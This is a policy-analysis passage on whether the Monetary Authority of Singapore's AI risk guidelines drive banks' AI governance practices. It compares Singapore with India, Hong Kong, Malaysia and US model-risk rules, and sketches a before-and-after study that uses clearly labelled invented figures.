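If Singapore's banks comply with MAS's new guidelines, it will be partly because MAS based the guidelines on what banks already did. In its 2024 paper, MAS reported that most of the banks it reviewed rated their AI by measures of impact, complexity and reliance. It also announced that it was considering guidance for all financial institutions that would build on the review. MAS then made impact, complexity and reliance the three rating factors in its draft of November 2025.

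The 2024 paper links a bank's reliance on AI to the autonomy it gives the system, as does the Reserve Bank of India's draft of June 2026. Indian officials could have read the paper in December 2024, eleven months before the Singapore draft and just as the Reserve Bank was setting up its AI committee. So even if an Indian document from early 2025 made the same link, Singapore could still be the source.

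Older guidance may have influenced the banks before MAS reviewed them. Most had written guidelines on areas such as the fair, ethical, accountable and transparent use of AI, which are the four FEAT headings in MAS's order. FEAT was nearly six years old by then, so the banks had had plenty of time to adopt it. But MAS wrote the description and may have replaced the banks' terms with its own. Some banks had also matched each principle to a control and to the department responsible for it. A bank that had not done so might have had no one responsible for applying its written principles.

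The most direct evidence that guidance shapes practice concerns fairness. MAS found that the scope of banks' fairness assessments could vary with the rules and expectations each bank faced, and gave as examples its own FEAT principles, the HKMA's 2019 principles and those of the Dutch central bank. If banks adjust their checks to what their supervisors have written, differences between the texts carry over into practice. A bank that took the HKMA's stricter wording literally would test its loan model differently in Hong Kong than in Singapore.

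The effect should be easiest to see at firms that MAS did not review, since the guidelines cover them too. A large bank that already has an inventory may only need to add a column, but a small insurer may have to start one. If it does so in 2027, the guidelines will very probably be the reason.

### Other reasons for banks to be alike

International banks often use one policy for the whole group. Inventories at the reviewed Singapore banks list the jurisdictions where the bank has approved each AI system. MAS warned that approval in one jurisdiction should not automatically count in another, because the data and conditions may differ. A bank with such an inventory would keep similar records in every country where it operates.

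Home-country rules may also have made practice more alike. Most of the banks MAS reviewed had extended their older model risk standards to AI. MAS cites SR 11-7, the American guidance of 2011, under which a model's validators should generally not be the people who developed or use it. An American bank's Singapore branch would have followed that rule whatever MAS wrote.

The American guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 excludes generative AI and MAS's guidelines do not, so American banks in Singapore can help show which rules have more influence. If they stop treating generative AI as a model at home but continue to validate it in Singapore, MAS's guidelines are probably the reason. If they stop validating it in both places, their home rules matter more. If a bank keeps validating it everywhere, the reason will be harder to determine, since the bank might be following MAS or just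 being careful.

Banks that use the same vendors can share weaknesses as well as strengths. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 76% of firms used models from OpenAI, and 63% had built internal workflows on general-purpose models that other companies had trained. MAS found that banks using such models may lack essential information about the data behind them and how the supplier tested them. If a bank in Manila and a bank in Mumbai rented the same model, they would lack the same information, and neither supervisor could get it from its bank.

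Supervisors also coordinate on individual banking groups through supervisory colleges, where the authorities that supervise an international bank discuss it together. In 2025 the HKMA took part in 28 college meetings covering 24 groups, and risk controls were among the subjects. Examiners from several countries could use these meetings to agree on what to ask a bank about its AI, which would make supervision more alike without any change to published guidance.

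### How far practice has converged

Practice has most plausibly converged among large banks, which increasingly treat AI as a matter of risk management and less as a separate question of ethics. Singapore's guidance had made this shift by 2026, and India's moved within a year from the committee's broad principles to a draft on model risk. Most of the FSB's practices follow the stages of an AI system's life. Banks seem to have made the same shift. Those in Singapore extended their model risk standards to AI, and some Indian firms told the Reserve Bank of India that they had added AI to their existing processes for approving products and managing risk. Large banks in the two countries probably manage AI risk in mostly similar ways.

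Caution is warranted even here, because South Korea's guidance moved the other way. Banks in Singapore and India also had model risk management before any AI guidance existed, so part of the similarity may have been there in 2018.

Large banks may also be growing more alike across borders while smaller firms in their own countries fall behind. The Indian firms with a board-level framework were mainly large banks. A large Indian bank may have more in common with a bank in Singapore than with a small co-operative bank in its own city. A study that sampled only the biggest banks in each country would find convergence but miss the growing gap between large and small firms.

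Malaysia is the only one of these countries with figures for two years, and they cover adoption alone. The share of banks with at least one AI application rose from 56% to 71%, and the share of insurers rose from 58% to 77%, according to The Sun, so the gap between the two groups grew from two percentage points to six. Business Today's *BNM Calls Banks To Put AI On The Board Agenda* (2026) reports that the central bank's governor was still urging firms in July 2026 to make AI a priority for their boards. This suggests that doing so was not yet the norm.

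The evidence against convergence is stronger on accountability, which nearly every AI text includes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked firms and regulators who should be responsible when AI is involved. Only 18% of firms and 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, while 35% of firms preferred to decide case by case. The respondents came from around the world, and those in Asia may think differently. But this much disagreement about a principle that most of them have in writing suggests that they interpret it differently even where the wording is the same.

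India's figures support the same conclusion. The Reserve Bank's digital lending rules already required lenders to assess borrowers in an auditable way, and its technology rules called for audit trails. Yet fewer than one in five firms with AI kept audit logs for it. This suggests that firms do not automatically apply a general duty to a new technology, though many of those without logs used AI only for marketing or to answer customers' questions, so they did not necessarily break the rules. The finding is an argument for specific AI guidance, but also a reason to doubt how much written rules achieve.

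### Measuring the effect of Singapore's guidelines

Once MAS's guidelines take effect, researchers could run a better test than any so far by comparing banks in Singapore with similar banks in a country that has no new guidance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of loan models with independent validation rises from 50% to 80% in Singapore and from 45% to 65% in the other country. The other country's 20-point rise is an estimate of what would have happened in Singapore without the guidelines. Subtracting it from Singapore's 30-point rise leaves an effect of 10 points.

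In this example the guidelines work, but the gap in practice between the two countries grows from 5 points to 15. When authorities introduce effective guidance at different times, practice will first become less alike, and will become more alike only once the countries that received guidance later catch up.

The comparison would underestimate MAS's effect if international banks extended Singapore's validation rules to their branches in the other country, because the share there would rise too. Suppose that share would otherwise have reached only 55%. The true effect in Singapore would then be 30 minus 10, or 20 points, twice the researcher's estimate. Comparing only local banks would reduce the problem, although local banks may copy their international rivals.

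The starting point also has to come before MAS published its draft in November 2025, because banks could begin preparing then. A study that started in October 2027 would miss whatever they had already changed. MAS's mid-2024 review is early enough. If MAS published simple counts from it, such as how many of the banks independently validated all their high-risk models, and asked the same banks again in 2029, researchers would have before-and-after figures on AI controls, which no Asian supervisor has yet provided.
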